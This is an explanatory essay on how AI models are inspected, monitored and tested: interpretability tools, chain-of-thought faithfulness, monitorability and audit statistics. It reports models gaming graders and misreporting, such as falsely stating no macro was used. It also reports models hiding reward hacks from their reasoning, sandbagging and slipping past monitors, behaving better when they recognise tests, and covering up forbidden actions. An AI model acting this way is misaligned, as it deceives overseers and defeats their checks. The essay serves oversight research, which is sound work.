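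Training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true or even readable, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of a description is true. The two models could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To test for a code in the finished versions, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

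### What the descriptions have uncovered

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had found earlier that a smaller Claude model considers its rhyme before it starts the second line. The new descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 does the same, since they already mentioned a rabbit at the line break.

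The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations at the line break. This worked about half the time. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other attempts gave muddled lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

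So the description captured something that affects what the model writes. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", and steering might have made that word more likely whether or not the model had a plan.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. It gave odd numbers much more often, and steering with random values had a weaker effect. The edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so this is better evidence that the descriptions captured how the model represented its situation. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the experiment did not seem to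 work through Anthropic's public service.

The method has also helped explain an unplanned fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to a Russian speaker before that word appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. In all five such conversations they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model began to write in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

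The model seemed to focus excessively on what the user's "real" language was, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is probably their most convincing case, because the descriptions led them to a fact they could confirm independently.

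In another case, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a programming task without using macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the descriptions referred to a grader and characterised the line as a way to mislead it. Anthropic has used the same method to look for models that recognise a test without mentioning it.

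Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on an auditing benchmark, in which the auditor has to discover a motive that researchers have trained into a model. Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained partly on invented documents about a University of Oxford study. The study had supposedly found 52 preferences common to all reward models, the models that score answers during training. They included preferences for chocolate in recipes and for answers that don't tell people to see a doctor. Further training had taught the target model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

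The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It succeeded if it found the root cause, which was that the model knew its odd habits exploited known flaws in reward models. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing the training data, just by talking to the model and reading the autoencoder's descriptions. The researchers had not reliably achieved this with earlier tools. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the idea behind it, and did not reliably improve the agents' success in any version of the test.

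The descriptions did not help agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training, because those agents found the invented study almost at once by searching for "reward model". The descriptions also did not help agents find many more of the individual habits.

An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have a harder task than these results suggest. The researchers knew from earlier work which layer contained the idea of reward-model flaws. When they trained the autoencoder on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned some of the habits but not the idea that connected them. The verbalizer had also started as a copy of the model under audit, so it already contained that model's information about the invented study. It is unclear how much of a successful description came from the activations rather than from this copied information.

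### Invented details

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check such claims against the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. A claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the FVE rose.

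The researchers also deleted claims from the descriptions one at a time. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to show whether any particular claim was true. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by other means.

All these checks compare a description with the text the model was reading. Suppose a description of the shopkeeper's file reads "small bakery, overdraft in March, applicant seems dishonest". The loan officer can see from the file that the shop is a florist's, but the file can't show her whether the model represented the applicant as dishonest. The model may really have represented the shop as a bakery and the applicant as dishonest, or the verbalizer may have made up both details. A verbalizer is a large language model, so it could use the activations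 to infer something likely that the original model never represented. Probes and sparse autoencoders carry out much simpler calculations, so they are less able to add details of their own.

Generating roughly 500 tokens to describe the activations for each token is impractical for conversations longer than about ten thousand tokens, so an auditor has to choose which parts to examine.

### How would anyone know that an explanation is true?

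An explanation can look convincing even when there is nothing to explain. Meloux and colleagues, whose paper on the dead salmon collected reports of plausible explanations from random networks, also trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than the same kind of probe trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes' success therefore did not show that BERT had learned to recognise sentiment.

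Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so a review that contains "dreadful" produces different numbers from one that contains "wonderful", and a probe can learn to tell the two apart. The probe's success therefore came largely from the words in the reviews and the probe's own training.

The researchers repeated an earlier experiment in which probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the model's activations for their names. Before the first layer, the probes already accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing the names through layers with random weights lowered this to about 38%. Trained layers raised it slightly above its starting level, and by the last layers they were clearly better than random ones. So the model seems to build up some knowledge of geography, but much less than comparing the probes with guessing would suggest.

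Meloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a general test. A researcher applies the same method to *B* random networks and counts how many do at least as well as the real model. The researcher then estimates the probability of getting a result this good by chance as (1 + that count) / (*B* + 1). If none of 20 random networks does as well, the estimate is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The test doesn't require retraining the large model, so it is practical even for the biggest ones.

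Comparison with random networks can show that an explanation describes something the model learned, but not that it is the right explanation, because several may fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Meloux and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny network, which serves as an example just as well as a lending model would.

Suppose two hidden units in a network, A and B, each switch on when a loan applicant's file contains a missed payment, and the network refuses the loan if at least one of them is on. An engineer looking for the part of the network that produces refusals uses a standard method. She switches off everything except the part she suspects and checks whether the decisions stay the same. When she keeps only A, they do, so she concludes that A is responsible. If she had kept only B, she would have concluded that B was. Preferring the simpler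 explanation doesn't help her choose between them, because the two are equally simple.

She can tell them apart by forcing a unit on when the file has no missed payment:

| | Missed payment | No missed payment | No missed payment, A forced on | No missed payment, B forced on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the network does | refuse | lend | refuse | refuse |
| Prediction if only A matters | refuse | lend | refuse | lend |
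| Prediction if only B matters | refuse | lend | lend | refuse |
| Prediction if both matter | refuse | lend | refuse | refuse |

All three explanations fit the ordinary files in the first two columns, but only the last also fits the experiments. The difference matters to the bank because an engineer who believed that only A mattered might remove it to stop the model from using missed payments, and the model would go on refusing the same people because of B. Researchers have seen the same thing in real language models: when they switch off one part, other parts make up for it.

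Causal interventions, such as forcing a unit on or steering with an edited description, are therefore the most direct answer to the problem. But the engineer could solve this example because she knew there were two units and what to do with them. In a large network, a backup route may operate only in certain contexts, and no one knows in advance which interventions would reveal it. An intervention can also mislead by activating a route that the model wouldn't otherwise use.

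Agreement between methods also helps if the methods are independent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions agreed well with the features from sparse autoencoders. But both tools learn by reconstructing activations, so they might miss the same things. The faulty Russian training examples are stronger support because they came from outside the model.

Some researchers think the failures are specific to certain methods and that better methods will remove them. Meloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements so far have been statistical controls, though not labeled as such. Others hold that a network carries out one particular algorithm, so there must be one true explanation. They may be right, but researchers would still need evidence that rules out the alternatives. Without it, Meloux and colleagues want researchers to report every explanation that fits, not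 just the one their method returned.

A more practical approach is to judge an explanation by what people can do with it. This gives researchers a way to find out that they are wrong, and two of the leading laboratories have moved in this direction. Researchers still need controls, because a random network might also do surprisingly well on a practical task.

### A change of aim at two laboratories

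Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that fully reverse-engineering neural networks was no longer its main goal. It would work on problems directly relevant to the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on practical tasks, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. It would try the simplest methods first, including asking the model or reading its reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only if those failed.

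Nanda and colleagues cited disappointment as one reason. Sparse autoencoders still made significant errors when reconstructing activations, and these errors showed no sign of going away. Networks compensated for the parts that researchers switched off, and overlapping concepts remained a problem. Meanwhile, models had become harder to explain because they now worked through long chains of reasoning, used tools and responded to the results. Most existing methods struggled with this behaviour.

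The team had also seen that partial understanding could be enough. Anthropic researchers had made a model less inclined to behave differently in tests by steering it with a direction derived from one pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. The team also wanted its research to pay off within about ten years, and took seriously the possibility that AI with human-level general abilities was two to five years away. It didn't claim that the more ambitious research was useless or should stop.

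One reader of the announcement objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important discoveries, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, let alone within ten years. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a continuing debate between this pragmatic approach and an ambitious one that aims to understand networks fully from the bottom up.

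Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that researchers using their approach may get good at the practical task without solving the problem behind it. A lie detector that responds only when a model openly reasons about lying could get a top score on a test and still miss a model that deceives without such reasoning. Someone who understood the model more fully would be more likely to notice this flaw.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at other levels of description, without always starting from the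 smallest parts.

Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than disappointment, although he also says that a complete account has proved difficult. Anthropic needs to catch misbehaviour during training and use, and to predict how training will affect later behaviour. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators must then find out why the model acted as it did, and its activations may hold evidence that its written output does not.

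The change is compatible with Cammarata's optimism. He may be right that the parts of a network are readable, even if Anthropic can't hold off until someone works out how they all fit together.

Lindsey reports that translating a model's activations into text is proving easier than fully explaining what happens inside it, and that Anthropic already uses such tools as the basis for monitoring its models in everyday use. His team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

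## Can a model's own account of its reasoning be trusted?

A model's account of its reasoning is useful evidence, but it can leave out whatever determined the answer. It is most reliable on problems that the model can't solve without writing down intermediate steps, and the newest models need to write down less.

A bank that rents its model has only the model's own words to explain a decision. The loan officer can ask the model why it refused the shopkeeper. She may also be able to read its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, though many developers show customers only a summary.

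If she asks afterwards why it refused, the model starts a new computation from the file, its refusal and her question, and writes a likely continuation. It can draw on some of the activations from its earlier answer, but it doesn't have to, and it can easily write a plausible reason for refusing a small shop from the file alone.

A model's chain of thought is more likely to reflect its real reasoning than an explanation written after the answer, because the model writes the chain of thought first and uses it to produce the answer. But the model also does a great deal of computation in its activations for every word, and none of that has to appear in the text. Training usually rewards the final answer, so it reinforces reasoning text that leads to good answers, whether or not that text is complete. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that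 produced the output.

### How a model adds two numbers

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that the model's explanation did not match its computation. One of several parallel paths in the model estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

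This is probably because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations by people who carry the one, and it learned to write similar ones. But that text didn't specify how to compute a sum within the model's own layers, so it learned whatever method worked. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes another unfamiliar method in the open model Llama 3.1 8B, which adds by manipulating circular representations of numbers. On a circle of months, for example, February is six steps after August. People rarely explain sums this way, so a model that learned its explanations from them would be unlikely to mention circles.

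The mismatch between a model's explanation and its actual reasoning does no harm when the model is adding numbers, because anyone can check the answer. But if a model recommends refusing a loan to a small shop and gives the standard reasons banks refuse such loans, the explanation could mislead the loan officer about how the model reached its recommendation.

### Can a model observe its own activations?

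Models may have some access to what happens inside them, despite the answer about carrying the one. Lindsey tested this more directly in experiments at Anthropic in 2025. He found the pattern of activations that represents a concept, for example by comparing a text in capital letters with the same text in ordinary type. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

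In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. It said this before the injection could have influenced anything else it wrote, so it couldn't have worked out the concept by rereading its own words. But it succeeded in only about 20% of trials, even at the layer and injection strength that worked best. It usually missed weak injections, and strong ones tended to make its replies incoherent. It didn't report injected thoughts in control runs without an injection, so lucky guesses don't explain the successes.

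In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model was more likely to call the word intentional and make up a reason for it. This suggests that the model uses its earlier activations to judge what it intended. It also shows that a model with some access to its activations can still give a false account of them.

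The officer's question is harder than these because an injected concept is one large artificial change, whereas a refusal may depend on thousands of small signals. The model in the experiment could report that it detected nothing, but a model asked to explain a refusal nearly always gives a reason. The officer would have no way to tell which reasons came from the model's activations and which were merely plausible.

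### What models leave out

Researchers can test a chain of thought without looking inside the model by planting something that changes the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. If a model switched to that option when given the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

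When hints changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being brief. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for exploiting hints, the models exploited them more but mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

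Other versions of the test gave higher figures. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of weights a model used for each word explained little of the difference.

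DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice as much as in Chen's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition matters a great deal, because Young scored the same chains of thought in two ways and got quite different results:

| Planted hint | Acknowledged, according to one AI judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of AI judges |
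|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in a previous conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is this | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword method counted any chain of thought containing a phrase such as "the professor believes" as an acknowledgement of the hint. The single judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. A model might write that the professor believes the answer is C, say that it will check for itself, and then find other grounds for C. The keyword method would count that as an acknowledgement, even though it would mislead a reader about why the model chose C. A model therefore has no single faithfulness rate, and a figure like 25% or 90%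 means little without the hints and scoring rule used to produce it.

It also matters whether an operator can read the chain of thought or only the final answer. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only about 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and exactly zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, although a final answer to a multiple-choice question is often too short to mention much. Either way, an officer who sees only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

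A planted hint is artificial, and models may behave differently without one. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A. If it gives a separate, plausible argument each time, at least one of them can't be the real reason for its answer. Reasoning models did this less than others, but their stated reasoning still wasn't entirely faithful.

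### When a model has to write its reasoning down

These results suggest that the chain of thought is a poor guide when a model uses a hint, which takes so little reasoning that the model doesn't need to write about it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argues that harder tasks are different. It distinguishes a model's *propensity* to think out loud from the *necessity* of doing so.

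Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers, and the last layer produces a word. Results from later layers can reach earlier ones only if the model writes them into its text and then reads that text. A long series of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the chain of thought.

Suppose a model has 60 layers and each layer can carry out one step. A calculation with 300 successive steps needs at least five passes through the layers, so the model has to write at least four intermediate words before the answer. Real models also have a limit on successive steps, although their layers do many things at once and real tasks don't divide into neat steps.

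The model could still write those intermediate words in a code that people can't read. Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely by default, because models learn to use language from human writing. They also accept that the text could show harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the activations. They still argue for monitoring because they think the most serious kinds of misbehaviour, such as sabotaging a project without getting caught, probably require long planning. A monitor, usually another AI model, can catch some of that planning even if the chain of thought is incomplete.

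Monitors that read models' reasoning have caught a lot of misbehavior. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks often wrote things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and one that had followed a planted instruction wrote that it was transferring money because of instructions on a website. It is unclear how often the models needed to write out these thoughts to act on them. They may simply tend to do so, and later training could remove that tendency.

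OpenAI researchers tried to measure monitorability directly in December 2025. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets and the code for the main measure, g-mean². This measure multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 bad cases and clears 80 of 100 innocent ones, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases. In these tests, monitors that read the chain of thought did considerably better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

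Google DeepMind researchers reached a similarly favourable result with a different measure. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning and whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same output. Leading models scored highly on both ratings when tested on difficult benchmarks. But text can contain enough reasoning to reach an answer without describing how the model reached it, as in the example of carrying the one. Emmons and colleagues say their method doesn't replace tests of models that are trying to avoid detection.

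The hint tests and the monitoring results are compatible because they concern different kinds of task. An AI agent that planned to move money out of the bank over several days would probably have to write down some of its plan. Refusing the shopkeeper a loan is closer to answering a multiple-choice question with a hint. The shopkeeper's postcode could tip the decision in a single step, and the model wouldn't need to mention it. So reading the chain of thought is likely to help the bank more in catching an elaborate scheme than in finding out why one applicant didn't get a loan.

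### Reasoning without words in 2026

Models have since become better at doing without written reasoning and at controlling what they write, but in March 2026 OpenAI found that their control was still limited. It gave 13 reasoning models instructions about their chains of thought, such as to avoid a particular word, and they complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. A model that can't leave out a word when asked would probably also struggle to leave out evidence of misbehaviour.

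GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, was much better at this. The news site Forkast gives its controllability as 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's monitorability has decreased and that it is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The model's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports significantly lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so the difference isn't just that Astra writes less.

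When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hid coded reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the necessity argument, but the number of such tasks grows as models become able to do more in their activations.

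These tests show what Astra can do when told to, not what it does by default. OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on reasoning text, some of the drop could come from Astra writing less that a monitor would notice.

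The cause of the change is disputed. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Astra used a new technique that may have made its reasoning less transparent. Other accounts describe Astra as a looped transformer, which runs its layers several times before it writes a word. If the 60-layer model above ran its layers four times for each word, it could take 240 steps per word, and the 300-step calculation would need only one intermediate word instead of four. OpenAI disputes The Information's report, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*. The company says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that this was not intentional, and it denies that the model's thinking has moved into a hidden layer.

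The trend doesn't require a looped design, though. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) studied how well models solve problems without a chain of thought and how well they control what it contains, as two proxies for monitorability. The ability to solve problems without written reasoning rose with some architecture changes, but also with lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model after it has learned to predict text.

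Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to 1/6 lowers the perplexity to 6. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at solving problems without written reasoning. Developers can't easily avoid this effect without giving up a general improvement, because the first stage of training aims to lower perplexity. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how the two are related in its own models. Anthropic has found the same kind of change in Claude Mythos 5.2, which solves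 more problems without writing out its reasoning.

Models' control over their chain of thought rose with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models had generated. The reinforcement learning result is a little surprising because OpenAI's March study found that control fell with more post-training, the training that follows text prediction. The effect may depend on what the reinforcement learning rewards. The trend isn't entirely new. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that in October 2026, Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control over its chain of thought than any current model. Nobody noticed this when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released because the test didn't exist yet.

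OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect, and neither shows that a monitor will miss a particular act. A model could be able to solve a problem silently and still write out all its reasoning, or be able to control its text and never use that ability to deceive. But OpenAI concluded that together the measures indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, was an author of this study and, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, of the 2025 paper that asked developers to report monitorability. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has also found several of the properties that monitorability depends on weakening, some faster than it expected.

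### Training the reasoning text

A model that is rewarded for good reasoning text and penalised for suspicious text can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by not writing about what it does. Google saw the second outcome in a small training run described in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes. The training put pressure on the model's thoughts as well as its answers. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model left out of its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the beginning of the run to 36.4% at the end.

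In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the thoughts, the model mentioned its hacks at about the same rate throughout, so the pressure on the thoughts probably caused the silence. Google didn't use the run for any production model.

Small amounts of such pressure may do little harm. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and after investigating, it concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

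Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a way to improve the text without penalising particular statements. Their extra stage of training rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's own output, using a measure called mutual information:

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output *Y*, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought *C*. If the bank's model refuses half of all applicants, someone who hasn't read the reasoning has one bit of uncertainty about the outcome. A chain of thought that makes the outcome certain removes all of that uncertainty, and one that leaves both outcomes equally likely removes none.

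The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its chain of thought, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on synthetic documents. The training made all three easier to monitor. In models that had not been altered this way, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer.

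This is probably the most hopeful result so far, because it suggests developers could repair some of the loss. But text can predict an output without giving its cause. If the model writes "the overdraft in March rules this out" before every refusal and never before approving a loan, a reader can predict each decision from its reasoning, even if the shopkeeper's postcode was the actual cause.

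## What can tests and audits establish about a system?

A test can prove that a system fails in a particular way, and a long run of passed tests can show that failures are probably rare under similar conditions. Testing cannot rule out a rare fault or prove that the system will behave the same way in situations nobody tried. Auditors can find more faults if they can also examine the weights, the training data and the developer's records, but they usually see only some of these and have to trust the developer about the rest.

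Testing has one big advantage over asking the model for its reasons, which is that it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. The bank can send its system the shopkeeper's file twice, changing only the postcode, and do the same with a thousand other files. It also has to send some files twice unchanged, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the two decisions differ more often when the postcode is changed than when the files are identical, the postcode affects the decision, whatever the chain of thought contains.

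### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the bank wants to know how often its system accepts a forged bank statement. It runs *n* independent tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to ask which failure rate would make a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

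The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Suppose a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure and is then used a million times a day. It may never fail, but the tests can't rule out 300 failures a day, because a system with that failure rate would still pass all 10,000 tests about one time in twenty. A failure that happens once in a million uses would occur about once a day, yet the tests would have only a 1% chance of finding it.

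The number of uses therefore matters as much as the failure rate. Under the same bound, a bank that handles fifty applications a day could expect at most one failure every two months or so. If the developer's model serves thousands of such banks, the bound allows for dozens of failures a day across all of them.

The formula also holds only if the tests are independent, and they often aren't. If the bank makes its 10,000 forgeries by changing the names and amounts in 100 originals, and the system treats all versions of an original alike, then the bank has in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 3%.

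A test also needs someone who can recognise a failure. The test with forged statements is easy to score because whoever made the forgeries knows which statements are false. Nobody can score the bank's refusals of honest applicants in the same way.

### New situations

The bound applies only to uses that resemble the tests. Suppose one loan file in 100,000 contains a combination of facts that always makes the system fail. A random sample of 10,000 old files has about a 10% chance of including one. If the combination first appears next year, because of a recession or a new kind of business account, no sample of old files can include it.

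Testers often respond by deliberately looking for hard cases, which is called red teaming. This usually finds faults much faster than random sampling, but testers lose the statistical bound because nobody knows how often cases like the ones they picked will come up in ordinary use.

Tests of a model's abilities have a similar weakness. A model that completes a task has the ability, but one that fails may have it too. The testers may have given it poor tools or instructions, or it may have done badly on purpose, as GPT-6 Astra could when OpenAI's testers pushed it to. And if a model completes every task, the testers can't tell where its limits are.

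METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, ran into this last problem with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not set an upper bound without developing more hard tasks. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. By November 2026, METR's researchers were warning that this kind of measurement was getting harder (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

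The system in use may also differ from the one that testers examined. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate models that block requests for help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Even a perfect test of the model with its classifiers on would not have shown how the system behaved in those conversations. To find the gap, someone had to check where the classifiers were running.

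### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Test scenarios often contain signs that they are artificial, such as an invented company, an unusually tidy set of documents or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

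A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers increased this awareness, the models behaved better, and when they reduced it, the models behaved worse. So some of the improvement probably came from the model recognising the tests.

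Test recognition can greatly raise the rule-of-three bound. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it takes a situation to be real, and it recognises 90% of tests. Only 1,000 of 10,000 clean tests then provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. The bound rises to 0.3%, or up to 3,000 failures a day at a million daily uses. If the model recognises 99% of tests, the bound is 3%, or up to 30,000 failures a day. An auditor can't make this correction without knowing how many tests the model recognised, and natural language autoencoders give only hints of unstated recognition.

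Taylor (2026) says in *Loss of Oversight*, a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, that the validity of some alignment audits is already under threat because models adjust their behaviour in tests. These audits look for aims the developer didn't intend. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

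Clean results are less informative when a model may have recognised the test, but failed tests remain just as informative. If the model misbehaves anyway, the developer has learned something important.

### What more access adds

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors needed much more than the ability to send a model questions. They distinguished black-box access from white-box access, and both from what they called outside-the-box access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. Each lets an auditor draw different conclusions:

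| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
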